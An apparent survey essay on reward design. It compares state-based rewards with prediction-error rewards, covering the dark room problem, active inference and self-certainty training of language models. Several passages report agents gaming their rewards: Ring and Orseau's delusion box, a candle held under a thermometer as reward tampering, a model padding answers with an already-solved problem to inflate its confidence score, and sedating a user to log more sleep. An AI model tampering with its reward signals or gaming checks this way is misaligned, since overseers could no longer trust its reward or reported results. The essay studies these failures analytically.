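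Knowledge may only ever be a means to something else, and an agent can sometimes be rewarded for that end instead. Diagnosis, for example, fits an ordinary POMDP if the doctor gets a reward for naming the right disease at the end. Araya-López and colleagues accept that many problems fit this pattern, but point out that surveillance never ends, and that a designer may send a robot to explore an area without yet knowing how anyone will use its discoveries. In such cases, the reward for knowledge stands in for purposes that nobody has specified.

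A belief-based reward is easier to work out than a reward based on a learned model's prediction error. Two agents that start with the same probabilities and the same model, and update by Bayes' rule, will reach the same belief from the same history. An outsider who knows the starting probabilities, the model and the history can therefore calculate the reward. When the model is learned, the outsider also needs to know how the agent learns and what it predicted before it had any evidence.

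### Adding the model to the state

A strong objection to this distinction is that the newcomer's prediction is itself a fact about the world, so it can be included in the state. Let the state be the pair (s, μ), where s is the room's temperature and μ is the agent's prediction. The local is in state (20, 20) and the newcomer is in state (20, 25). The reward −(s − μ)² is then a fixed function of the state, and it gives 0 for the local and −25 for the newcomer, as before. Any self-constructed reward can be made a fixed function of the state in the same way, by adding whatever it depends on in the agent to the state.

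The objection is mathematically correct. The newcomer's next prediction depends only on its current prediction and the room's temperature, so the pair contains everything needed to predict the next pair, which is the condition reinforcement learning relies on. Values no longer go out of date, because (20, 25) and (20, 20) are separate states with separate values. The agent can also plan for its own learning. If the newcomer stays in the room, its future penalties are 25, 6.25, 1.56 and so on, adding up to 33.3. If it moves to the corridor, they start at 1 and add up to 1.33, so it should move.

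The most obvious drawback is that the state space grows. A hundred possible temperatures and a hundred possible predictions make 10,000 pairs. If the model is a neural network with a million parameters, the state gains a million dimensions, and the agent has to forecast how each action will change the network's parameters. If the agent instead plans as if its model were fixed, its reward again drifts as the model learns.

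Including μ in the state also has a conceptual drawback, because everything odd about the reward remains and is only described differently. The two agents are in the same room but now count as being in different states, so they get different rewards. The newcomer's reward rises because its state changes as it learns. An observer has to look inside the agent to find out what state it is in. Every pair with s equal to μ is equally good, so the agent still has no target temperature.

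If the state can include the agent's whole history, we again have the problem that some reward fits any behaviour. Bowling and colleagues describe this limiting case, in which the reward for a new experience is the utility of the history with that experience minus its utility without it. This reward exists whenever every history has a utility, but computing it may require a perfect memory of the past, which no real agent has.

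It is more useful to ask how much of the agent the state must include for the reward to be a fixed function of it. If the reward is for food in the room, the state doesn't need to include anything about the agent. If food is worth more to a hungry animal, the state must include how hungry the animal is. If the reward depends on the prediction error of a learned model, the state must include the whole model and the rule by which it learns.

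### Goals that need memory

State-based rewards have their own limits, some of which disappear when the state includes more information. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether any Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier.

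Rewarding individual button presses can't capture the following task. An agent walks through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. It should press each colour once, in either order. Suppose some reward makes red-blue and blue-red the best policies, each with a total of M. Together they earn 2M. Red-red and blue-blue consist of the same four presses, so together they also earn 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and the reward doesn't distinguish the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. Letting the two acceptable policies earn slightly different totals doesn't help, because the two pairs always have the same sum.

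For a similar reason, no reward suits the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer may therefore need to know the agent's environment before writing the reward.

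Bowling and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the fifth condition in their theorem, under which adding the same experience to the start of two histories can shrink the preference between them but can't reverse it. In the button task, the first press does reverse the preference, since blue is the better second press after red and red is better after blue.

Their analysis of risk reaches the same conclusion. Suppose a fair coin toss gives an agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses between receiving 0 and receiving 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the coin's result always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the agent's objective subtracts more than 2 units of reward for each unit of variance, it should choose the opposite, which it can do only if it remembers the coin's result.

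Adding memory solves both problems. If the state in the second room includes the colour of the first press, the reward can be 1 for a different colour. A prediction-error reward can also favour different colours. If the agent has a fixed model which predicts that the second colour will differ from the first, and the agent is penalised by 1 when the prediction fails, then red-blue and blue-red earn 0 and the other two policies earn −1. So rewards computed from a model can express goals that no reward on the original state can, but they do so by supplying the missing memory, which a designer could also add directly to the state.

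Both kinds of reward are limited by being a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reward can't represent incommensurable values, which share no common scale. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If no gain in punctuality could justify any loss of safety, there is no finite exchange rate between the two, and the continuity condition fails. Prediction errors would also need exchange rates, in the form of precisions.

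### Inside and outside the body

A biologist might object that the contrast between the world and the agent makes no sense for animals, because nothing outside an animal gives it a reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, make this point about the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" in the environment sends rewards to the agent. They call the diagram seriously misleading as a picture of an animal, because an animal's brain produces its own reward signals, for instance through its dopamine system. They redraw it so that the organism contains both the learning agent and an internal environment that includes the critic, which makes all rewards internal to the organism.

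This is true, but it concerns where the computation happens. What the result depends on is a separate matter, and all four combinations exist:

| | Depends on the world, including the body | Depends on the agent's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Computation inside the agent** | A brain signals reward when blood sugar rises from a low level | A brain penalises the errors of its own learned predictions |
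| **Computation outside the agent** | A game adds points when the player reaches food | A developer's program scores a model's forecasts against what happened |

The bottom right cell describes the pretraining of a language model. The developer's computer calculates the loss, but two models that predict differently have different losses on the same text. The top left cell describes the opposite case, a signal that comes from inside an animal but doesn't depend on what the animal expected.

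Singh, Lewis and colleagues draw part of this distinction in a follow-up paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The reward signal for food arises in the brain, but it depends on the food and on how full the animal is. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Their motivation also came partly from properties of the puzzles. Singh and colleagues conclude that we can't use the location of a reward signal to distinguish doing something for its own sake from doing it for a result.

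Their 2009 simulations show how an internal reward can still be state-based. An agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it wasn't hungry raised its fitness by one. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn from them for 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

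| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst in a hungry agent. The ideal penalty was small, about 0.04. Some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents drank plenty and ate too little. The best reward for a learner therefore differed from its fitness, but it was still a fixed function of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. An agent that is both gets −0.05, whatever it predicted.

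Singh and colleagues think that evolution also built in rewards for exploration and play, because these helped animals to reproduce. If an animal inherits a reward that depends on its prediction errors, the rule for calculating the reward stays the same throughout its life, but the reward for being in a particular room changes as the animal gets to know it. An inborn reward can therefore be either state-based or self-constructed.

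### Goals that the agent chooses

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, makes nearly the same distinction. He calls an objective exogenous if its definition doesn't refer to any feature of the agent, so that the same signal can be used to score every agent, whereas an endogenous objective depends on features of the agent. He is more interested in how people come up with new goals than in penalties for failed predictions.

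Gershman's framework has two levels. On the lower level, the agent has a goal state g and gets a reward of 1 when it is in that state and 0 otherwise. While g stays the same, this is an ordinary state-based reward. On the upper level, the agent's actions are choices of g, and the state consists of the current goal and some internal features of the agent. Gershman calls the value function of this level a subjective function. It scores a goal according to what the agent currently knows or can do, so two agents in the same place can have good reason to choose different goals.

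Gershman accepts the augmented-state objection. Any two-level problem of this kind is equivalent to a single-level one with a larger state, and he notes that modellers routinely treat an animal's hunger as part of its environment. He defends the two levels partly on computational grounds. With 100 places and 100 possible goals, the single-level problem has 10,000 combinations, whereas an agent that has settled on a goal only has to plan over 100 places. The drawback is that the agent may keep pursuing a bad goal. Gershman observes that people do this too, and that stubbornness can be useful when many goals compete for attention.

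He also argues that the two levels describe something real about people. An agent with one fixed reward can still have subgoals, such as walking to a tree before picking its fruit, but only the fruit is rewarding in itself. Having a baby is different, because it can radically change what a person finds rewarding. A single lifelong reward function with "has a child" as one of its inputs could also describe this change, but that function would have to contain the values of parenthood years before the person held them.

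Letting agents choose their own rewards creates an obvious problem. What stops an agent from deciding that every state is infinitely rewarding? Gershman's answer for animals is natural selection, since a creature that enjoys falling off cliffs won't live long. An artificial agent may have no such check, so he makes resistance to self-deception one of five requirements for a good subjective function. The others are that it should:

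- lead the agent to attempt many different goals;
- favour goals within reach, and drop them once the agent has achieved them;
- reuse calculations that the agent already makes;
- not depend heavily on how the designer describes the state, for example on whether hunger is part of it.

He proposes the expected sum of future reward prediction errors, which he argues meets all five requirements. But he grants that the two-level mathematics alone does not rank one subjective function above another. The requirements come from his view of what a capable agent should be like. So even when an agent constructs its own rewards, someone or something outside it has determined how it constructs them.

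### Preferences learned from experience

An active inference agent without a reward signal usually still gets its goal from the designer, as in the mountain car example. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) let an agent form some of its own preferences. They wanted to explain why infants reach for things that touch them even when nobody rewards them.

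They divide the agent's observations into two groups. Some matter for survival, and the preferences for these stay fixed. Others, such as the feel of an arm, can vary without harm. For these, the agent learns a "self-prior", a probability distribution over its past sensations, and treats the common ones as preferred. In the simpler of their two models, the agent counts how often it has had each observation and turns the counts into probabilities. It starts with equal probabilities, so at first it has no preference. When it plans, it uses these probabilities as the target in its expected free energy.

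In the experiment, a simulated agent got used to the sight and feel of its own bare arm. When a sticker then appeared on its left arm, the sensations no longer matched its experience, and the agent reached for the sticker with its right hand. It received no reward for reaching or for touching stickers. In the simpler of two models, the agent knew from the start what each action would do, so only the self-prior could change its behaviour. In the second, built from neural networks, it also had to learn the effects of its actions.

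This reward changes with what the agent has observed, even when the sticker and the arm stay the same. Suppose the agent starts with a count of one for "bare arm" and one for "sticker", and then feels a bare arm 98 times. The probabilities are now 0.99 and 0.01, so by the conversion from preferences to rewards, a bare arm is worth ln 0.99 = −0.01 and a sticker is worth ln 0.01 = −4.61. Suppose the sticker is then put on and won't come off. After the agent has felt it 100 times, the sticker has a probability of 0.505 and is worth −0.68, while a bare arm is worth −0.70, so the agent now slightly prefers to have the sticker.

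Unlike the newcomer's reward, this one makes a particular outcome the goal at any given moment. Long experience also gives the preference some stability, because one odd sensation barely changes the counts. But the goal is only what has usually happened. The agents that learned to seek out obstacles because they kept running into them had the same kind of preference. Kim and colleagues limit this danger by keeping the survival preferences fixed, so their agent wouldn't come to like hunger after going hungry for a long time, but someone still has to decide for which sensations the agent can safely learn its preferences from experience.

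### Rewards grounded in the environment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue for "grounded" rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment as a consequence of what the agent does. They mainly object to training AI systems on human judgements, such as an expert's rating of a cake recipe that nobody has baked yet. The rating can't reward a recipe for being better than the expert realises, so it limits how good the agent can become. People can still provide grounded rewards, for example by eating the cake and reporting whether it was tasty. Other examples are exam results for a language tutor, carbon dioxide measurements for an agent working on climate change, and resting heart rate, sleep and activity for a health assistant.

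The health assistant shows how much this differs from a self-prior. Suppose a user has slept five hours a night for a year. An assistant whose preferences came from its past observations would prefer five hours, and would try to return the user to five if they began sleeping eight. An assistant with a reward for sleep duration would favour eight from the start, regardless of what it had observed.

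Prediction is still important in Silver and Sutton's design. Their agent learns a model of how its actions affect the world, such as what recommending a gym would do to the user's heart rate, and plans with it. When a forecast fails, the agent corrects the model, but the error itself doesn't lower the reward. If the user's health improves much more than the agent predicted, the prediction error is large and the reward is high.

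They propose a reward that depends on the user's goal, rather than a single fixed one. A neural network could take in what the user says and what the sensors measure, and output the reward as a number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for one who wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. Feedback on how satisfied the user is would adjust the network over time. Like Gershman's framework, this has two levels, but the top level is the user's satisfaction instead of the agent's own state. The reward can change while the user's heart rate stays the same, but only because what the user says, which is also outside the agent, has changed. An observer could in principle work out the reward from the user's messages, the sensor data and a copy of the network.

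"Grounded" is a looser term than "state-based". Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes accuracy and error rates. If the accuracy is that of the agent's own forecasts, the signal comes from the environment but also depends on what the agent predicted. A prediction error always depends partly on the world, because it compares the prediction with a real observation. The newcomer can't get a reward of 0 in a room at 20 °C by predicting 25. The error lacks grounding only in that the newcomer's own prediction sets the standard for the room's temperature.

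Grounding also leaves open which signals to reward. In a reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone already knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about human welfare. The health assistant is a mild example of the difficulty. Anyone with access to the sleep tracker can check the assistant's reward, but a reward for hours slept would also favour sedating the user.

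## Low prediction error without a good outcome

An agent can achieve low prediction error without doing anything useful. It can go somewhere predictable, block or alter its senses, or change its model or the confidence it assigns to the model's predictions. This is even easier than sedating a user to raise their logged hours of sleep without making them any healthier.

The objection is nearly as old as the theory. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel wrote in their 2009 mountain car paper that friends and colleagues invariably answered with something like "I should just close my eyes or head for a dark room". A commenter quotes the passage in the LessWrong discussion *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*.

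### A garden and a dark room

Suppose an agent can spend 20 steps in either a garden or a dark room. In the garden it sees one of four equally likely sights at each step. Each sight has a probability of one quarter, and so a surprise of 2 bits, which adds up to 40 bits over 20 steps. In the dark room the agent expects darkness and gets it, so its total surprise is almost zero. An agent that only minimises surprise should choose the dark room.

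An agent that stays in a dark room will get hungry, but its hunger is predictable too. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes Klein on what a person lying in the dark could predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Hunger gives the agent a reason to leave only if it conflicts with an expectation. Suppose the agent expects to be fed and gives hunger a probability of 1 in 1,024, so each hungry step adds 10 bits of prediction error. If it stays without food, it will be hungry from step 5 to step 20. If the expectation is fixed, these 16 steps would add 160 bits, so the agent leaves for the garden, where there is food.

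If the agent can revise its expectation, the prediction error shrinks. Suppose it moves its probability of hunger halfway towards 1 after every hungry step. The first hungry step then produces 10 bits of error, the next 1.0 and the one after that 0.4. The total for all 16 steps is about 12 bits, so the agent scores better by starving in the dark than by eating in the garden. A slower learner, whose starting expectation carries as much weight as 1,024 past observations, would accumulate 116 bits if it stayed, so it would leave.

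Even a fixed expectation gives the agent a reason only to eat, not to stay in the garden. If one meal keeps hunger away for the next four steps, the agent can sit in the dark and go out at every fifth step:

| Plan for 20 steps | Expectation of being fed | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garden | Any | 40 |
| Stay in the dark room | None | 0 |
| Stay in the dark room | Fixed | 160 |
| Stay in the dark room | Quickly revised | 12 |
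| Stay in the dark room, but eat in the garden at every fifth step | Fixed | 8 |

### Surprise relative to a creature's model

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston argues that surprise exists only relative to a model. Every agent that stays in the dark room experiences the same darkness, but their surprise ranges from 0 to 160 bits because they expect different things. Cave animals find darkness unsurprising, whereas people leave because they expect a more varied and better-fed life.

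According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018), an agent without preferences reaches its lowest free energy when its model fits the world, whereas an agent with preferences must also reach the outcomes it prefers. So the agent leaves the dark room because of its preferences, since it could stay there and still predict accurately.

Thornton thought this made the theory too easy to satisfy. He imagined four robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, and all see a blob of pink pixels. The first assumes that solid objects produce its pixels, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag to look at. The fourth understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch,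 and flees. If the theory allows any model, it allows any of these behaviours.

Friston replied that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy for its environment. But in the garden example, the agent that doesn't expect food has the lowest prediction error, and it is eliminated only because it starves. Friston would say that a dead animal no longer keeps its surprise low, so selection for survival and selection for low surprise are the same. He accepts that this is a tautology, "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist", and compares it to the tautology about fitness in natural selection. Clark objected that many kinds of animal share a wood, each suited to it in a different way, so the environment alone doesn't determine what a creature should expect.

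Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, separates three versions of the dark room problem:

- The negative problem is why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't avoid stimulation altogether.
- The positive problem is why such an agent would play, explore or take advantage of a windfall.
- The triviality problem is whether the theory still rules anything out once it can explain all this behaviour.

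Friston's reply solves the negative problem but not the positive one. An agent with the right expectations finds the dark room surprising, but an agent that expects only to be fed can still spend 80% of its steps in the dark.

Sims considers adding a separate system that learns to seek rewards by trial and error. This would deal with the dark room problem, but prediction would no longer explain all action. The alternative is to say that some expectations are deeper than others. Gershman and Daw had asked whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be surprising. Sims answers that a deeper expectation of having food and other resources would lead the person to accept it.

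But years of hunger ought to revise that deeper expectation. Sims suggests that natural selection built it into the body, for example into the metabolism, where experience can't revise it. The explanation then extends to all living things, including bacteria whose chemical clocks reset when light comes at an unexpected time. Sims grants that a principle this broad may have no empirical content of its own, though it could still help researchers develop more specific theories.

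### Optimism and pessimism

Sun and Firestone illustrate the triviality problem with a dispute between B. F. Skinner and Noam Chomsky. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour. Chomsky objected that children imitate the sounds of cars and aeroplanes although nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves, and Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma in the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger in them. One could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still.

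Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that creatures need optimistic predictions. On their account, a body keeps expecting enough glucose throughout a famine, and the high precision of that expectation is innate. Habits and other people can make further expectations precise, and a hunger striker's ideology can temporarily outweigh the body's expectations. They also call the theory highly testable, because once you specify a creature's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else should follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This would be a real test if researchers could measure the expectations before observing the behaviour.

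In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answered with the Homeostatic Room, a dark room with a nutrient drip and a thermostat. An agent with a fixed expectation of being fed would have almost no prediction error there, but most people would want to leave. Expectations about the body therefore explain only why people don't starve. Expecting friends and mountain hikes would make people leave, but they argue that such predictions are optimistic only for people who want those things. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation.

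They also object that people sometimes act against their pessimistic predictions. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people act to fulfil their predictions, this person should drink more. The objection is strong against a theory that has only one kind of prediction, but weaker against models that store forecasts and preferences separately, because these can forecast a drunken evening under one plan and choose a different plan.

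Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that an agent driven only by errors may act too slowly. If an error signal indicates only that a guess was wrong, the agent may need many more guesses, like a parent offering a fussy toddler one snack after another. An agent facing an approaching lion doesn't have time for that. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the right answer, the brain might as well send the answer instead.

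### Curiosity as a reason to leave

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent should accept some surprise now in order to predict better later. This argument alone doesn't explain why an agent would leave the dark room. The agent already predicts perfectly there, so if it can stay, learning about the garden can't lower its future error. Its reason to leave has to come from the separate information-gain term in expected free energy, which Seth and colleagues also rely on.

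In an earlier proposal, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) score a plan by the divergence between its likely outcomes and the preferred ones. As with the commuter's drinks, minimising this divergence amounts to maximising expected reward plus entropy, so it rewards variety. The entropy matters more when the options are about equally good, which they suggest is why people like more variety in chocolate bars than in cars.

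The garden shows how these scores differ. Leave hunger aside, and suppose the agent's preferred distribution gives each of the four sights and darkness a probability of one fifth. While the garden is new, each sight gives the agent 2 bits of information about its layout. Once the garden is familiar, the sights are still unpredictable but no longer informative. The costs per step, in bits, are:

| | Dark room | New garden | Familiar garden |
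|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise under an honest forecast | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Divergence from preferred outcomes | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Expected free energy | 2.32 | 0.32 | 2.32 |

Under expected free energy, the agent goes to the new garden, but once the garden is familiar, the agent has no reason to prefer it to the dark. Under the divergence, the agent stays in the garden for its variety, but a screen showing four random patterns would give it equal reason to stay.

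Information seeking therefore solves the exploration part of the positive problem. It doesn't explain why people replay a favourite song or why a terminally ill patient finally takes a long-planned trip, two of Sun and Firestone's examples. Seth and colleagues grant that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, but they don't count this as a failure because they describe the free energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses.

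Sun and Firestone also object that Seth and colleagues never specify how far ahead the agent looks. That distance can change what the agent does. With a fixed expectation of being fed, an agent that looks four steps ahead compares 0 bits in the dark with 8 in the garden, and stays in the dark. If it looks six steps ahead, it compares 20 bits in the dark with 12 in the garden, and leaves.

### Altered senses

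An agent can make the garden as predictable as the dark room by wearing a blindfold. If it can also alter the signals from its body, it can satisfy even a fixed expectation of being fed by making its stomach signal fullness without eating.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave idealised agents a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program it to replace what it would have observed with anything else. They compared four agents:

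- A reinforcement learning agent, which receives its reward as part of its observations, uses the box to show itself the highest reward.
- A goal-seeking agent uses it to show itself that it has reached its goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent uses it to produce observations that are easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which wants observations that rule out possible worlds, has no use for the box, because it learns nothing from signals that it wrote itself.

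The box makes both the reinforcement learning agent and the prediction-seeking agent fail. This raises a doubt about state-based rewards, because a real agent receives only signals about the state of the world.

Suppose a room is at 10 °C and an agent's reward is −(o − 20)², where o is a thermometer reading. The agent can run a heater, which brings the room to 20 °C and subtracts 5 from the reward. It can also hold a candle under the thermometer, which brings only the reading to 20 °C and subtracts 1. The total reward is −5 with the heater and −1 with the candle, so the agent uses the candle. If the reward were −(s − 20)², where s is the room's temperature, the total would still be −5 with the heater, but it would be −101 with the candle.

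*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) would count using the candle as tampering with the input to the reward function. An agent could also tamper with the function itself, for instance by rewriting it to return 100 in any room. The paper describes a planning agent that has no incentive to do either. It scores every plan with its current reward function, so rewriting the function gains nothing if the room stays cold. It also applies that function to its beliefs about the state rather than directly to the reading. If the agent understands what the candle does, it expects the candle to leave the room at 10 °C, so it runs the heater.

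This works only if the agent has a good model of its own senses. An agent that mistakes the reading for the temperature of the room will use the candle and believe that the room is warm. An agent that has no model and repeats whatever brought it reward will also learn to use the candle if its reward comes from the reading. State-based rewards remove the incentive to seek out predictable places or adopt convenient predictions, since neither warms the room. But any agent that learns about the state through signals it can change could still change those signals instead of the state.

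### Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A language model that solves maths problems can't reduce its prediction error by moving to a dark room, but training can make it more confident without making it more accurate. Reinforcement learning on such problems usually rewards a model when its final answer matches a known correct one. In 2025, several groups instead computed the reward from the model's own output.

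*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) surveys these rewards. One is the average log probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, which is the negative of those tokens' average surprisal. Others are based on agreement between the model's answers. In majority voting, the model answers each problem several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. The method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups answers by meaning and rewards the model for concentrating its answers on fewer meanings.

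*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for "self-certainty", a measure of how far its next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the whole answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.12, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 2.08.

They trained models on 7,500 maths problems. A model wrote seven answers to each problem, and training strengthened those with above-average self-certainty. For comparison, they trained the same models with correct answers and with the model's own most common answers. The scores of a 3-billion-parameter model, in percent, were:

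| Source of reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Self-certainty came within a few points of correct answers in maths and did better on code, although the training problems contained only maths.

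Some of the gains from such rewards come from models learning to respond in the right form. Intuitor raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training the model had answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy in the model's token probabilities and found improvements across model families and sizes. They note large gains for some maths models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions.

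*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) used a single unlabelled problem for training. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) reports that ten training steps on that problem brought larger gains than thousands of examples with carefully designed rewards. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training probably brought out abilities that the model already had.

Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model measuring self-certainty was updated along with the one in training.

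### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems, using either majority voting or correct answers to set the reward. On three sets of competition problems, majority voting at first matched or beat training on correct answers, but with longer training its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five rewards of this kind, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

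He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening, meaning that training strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. Suppose a model answers "12" 60% of the time and "15" 40% of the time, and the correct answer is 15. Let each round of training multiply the odds of the rewarded answer by e, or about 2.72:

| Round | Majority voting: share of "12" | Majority voting: accuracy | Correct answers: accuracy |
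|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 93% |

If the correct answer had been 12, majority voting would have raised accuracy to 97%. Sharpening therefore helps on problems where the model's most likely answer is right, and most of the early gains come from those problems.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. The reward was minus the model's surprise at its own words. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident of the answer it already preferred. Still, training on any one of six problems where the preferred answer was wrong led the model to solve two unrelated problems that it had previously got wrong.

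How a run failed depended on the reward. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. When it was an average over tokens, the model filled its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. Runs that used self-certainty or majority voting declined most slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data, which fits the good results Zhao and colleagues reported.

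The number of training problems also mattered. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, reward consistently rose while accuracy did not. Even training on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong did no lasting damage, and the model's scores on other problems improved.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some changes to a network affect the answer to only one problem, while others push all the answers in the same direction, such as towards a particular number. In Ding's simplified model, with N problems, the parameters specific to one problem receive only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameters receive the signal from all of them. When there are few problems, the model becomes confident of a separate answer to each before any shared push has grown large. When there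 are many, this takes longer, and the shared push can become dominant. The model then gives the same answer to every problem and gets the full reward for agreement, just as the agent in the dark room gets a perfect score for prediction.

With two possible answers and three samples per problem, a shared push grows only while the model gives its preferred answers a probability below about 79%. The number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly

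N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F* / F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial shared push, λ is how strongly it affects each problem, and a is the model's initial confidence. F(a) is the rate at which confidence in one answer grows by itself, and F* is the highest value of that rate. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²N ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, this means about 370 problems for a model that starts at 60% on its preferred answers, and about 1,900 for one that starts at 70%.

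Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory could rank runs by risk, but its predictions for individual runs from the initial network were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Rewarding varied answers across problems stopped the shift towards one answer, but the instability moved to another shared pattern and the model still lost accuracy.

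He and colleagues think that rewards that don't come from the model's confidence are more promising for long training. One example is reinforcement pre-training, in which the model can't change the text it has to predict. They also tested the game Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic, so they let the model check its own solutions.

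Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters became more accurate with this reward than when the reward was the negative of their surprise at their own words. Around step 200, the checks became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80% with either of two wordings of the checking instruction. The base model of the same size improved with only one of them.

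## Reward for low, high or falling prediction error

The dark room and the overconfident language model both result from rewarding low error. A designer can instead reward high error or falling error. If eₜ is the error at step t, the three rewards are −eₜ, +eₜ and eₜ₋₁ − eₜ.

Suppose an agent can spend four steps looking at a blank wall, at a television that shows random noise, or around a room it has never seen. It can't learn to predict the noise, but it soon learns the room:

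| | Error at each step | Total of minus the error | Total of plus the error | Total fall after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy television | 4, 4, 4, 4 | −16 | 16 | 0 |
| New room | 4, 2, 1, 0 | −7 | 7 | 4 |

Rewarding low prediction error favours the wall, rewarding high error favours the television, and rewarding falling error favours the room. Researchers have trained artificial agents on versions of all three rewards.

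### Low error

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents whose only aim was to keep their surprise low. The name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. A SMiRL agent has no preferred outcomes and learns what to expect from the states it has visited in the current episode:

1. The agent chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state.
2. The agent receives the logarithm of the probability that its density, a probability distribution fitted to the states visited so far, gives to the new state. This is minus the surprise.
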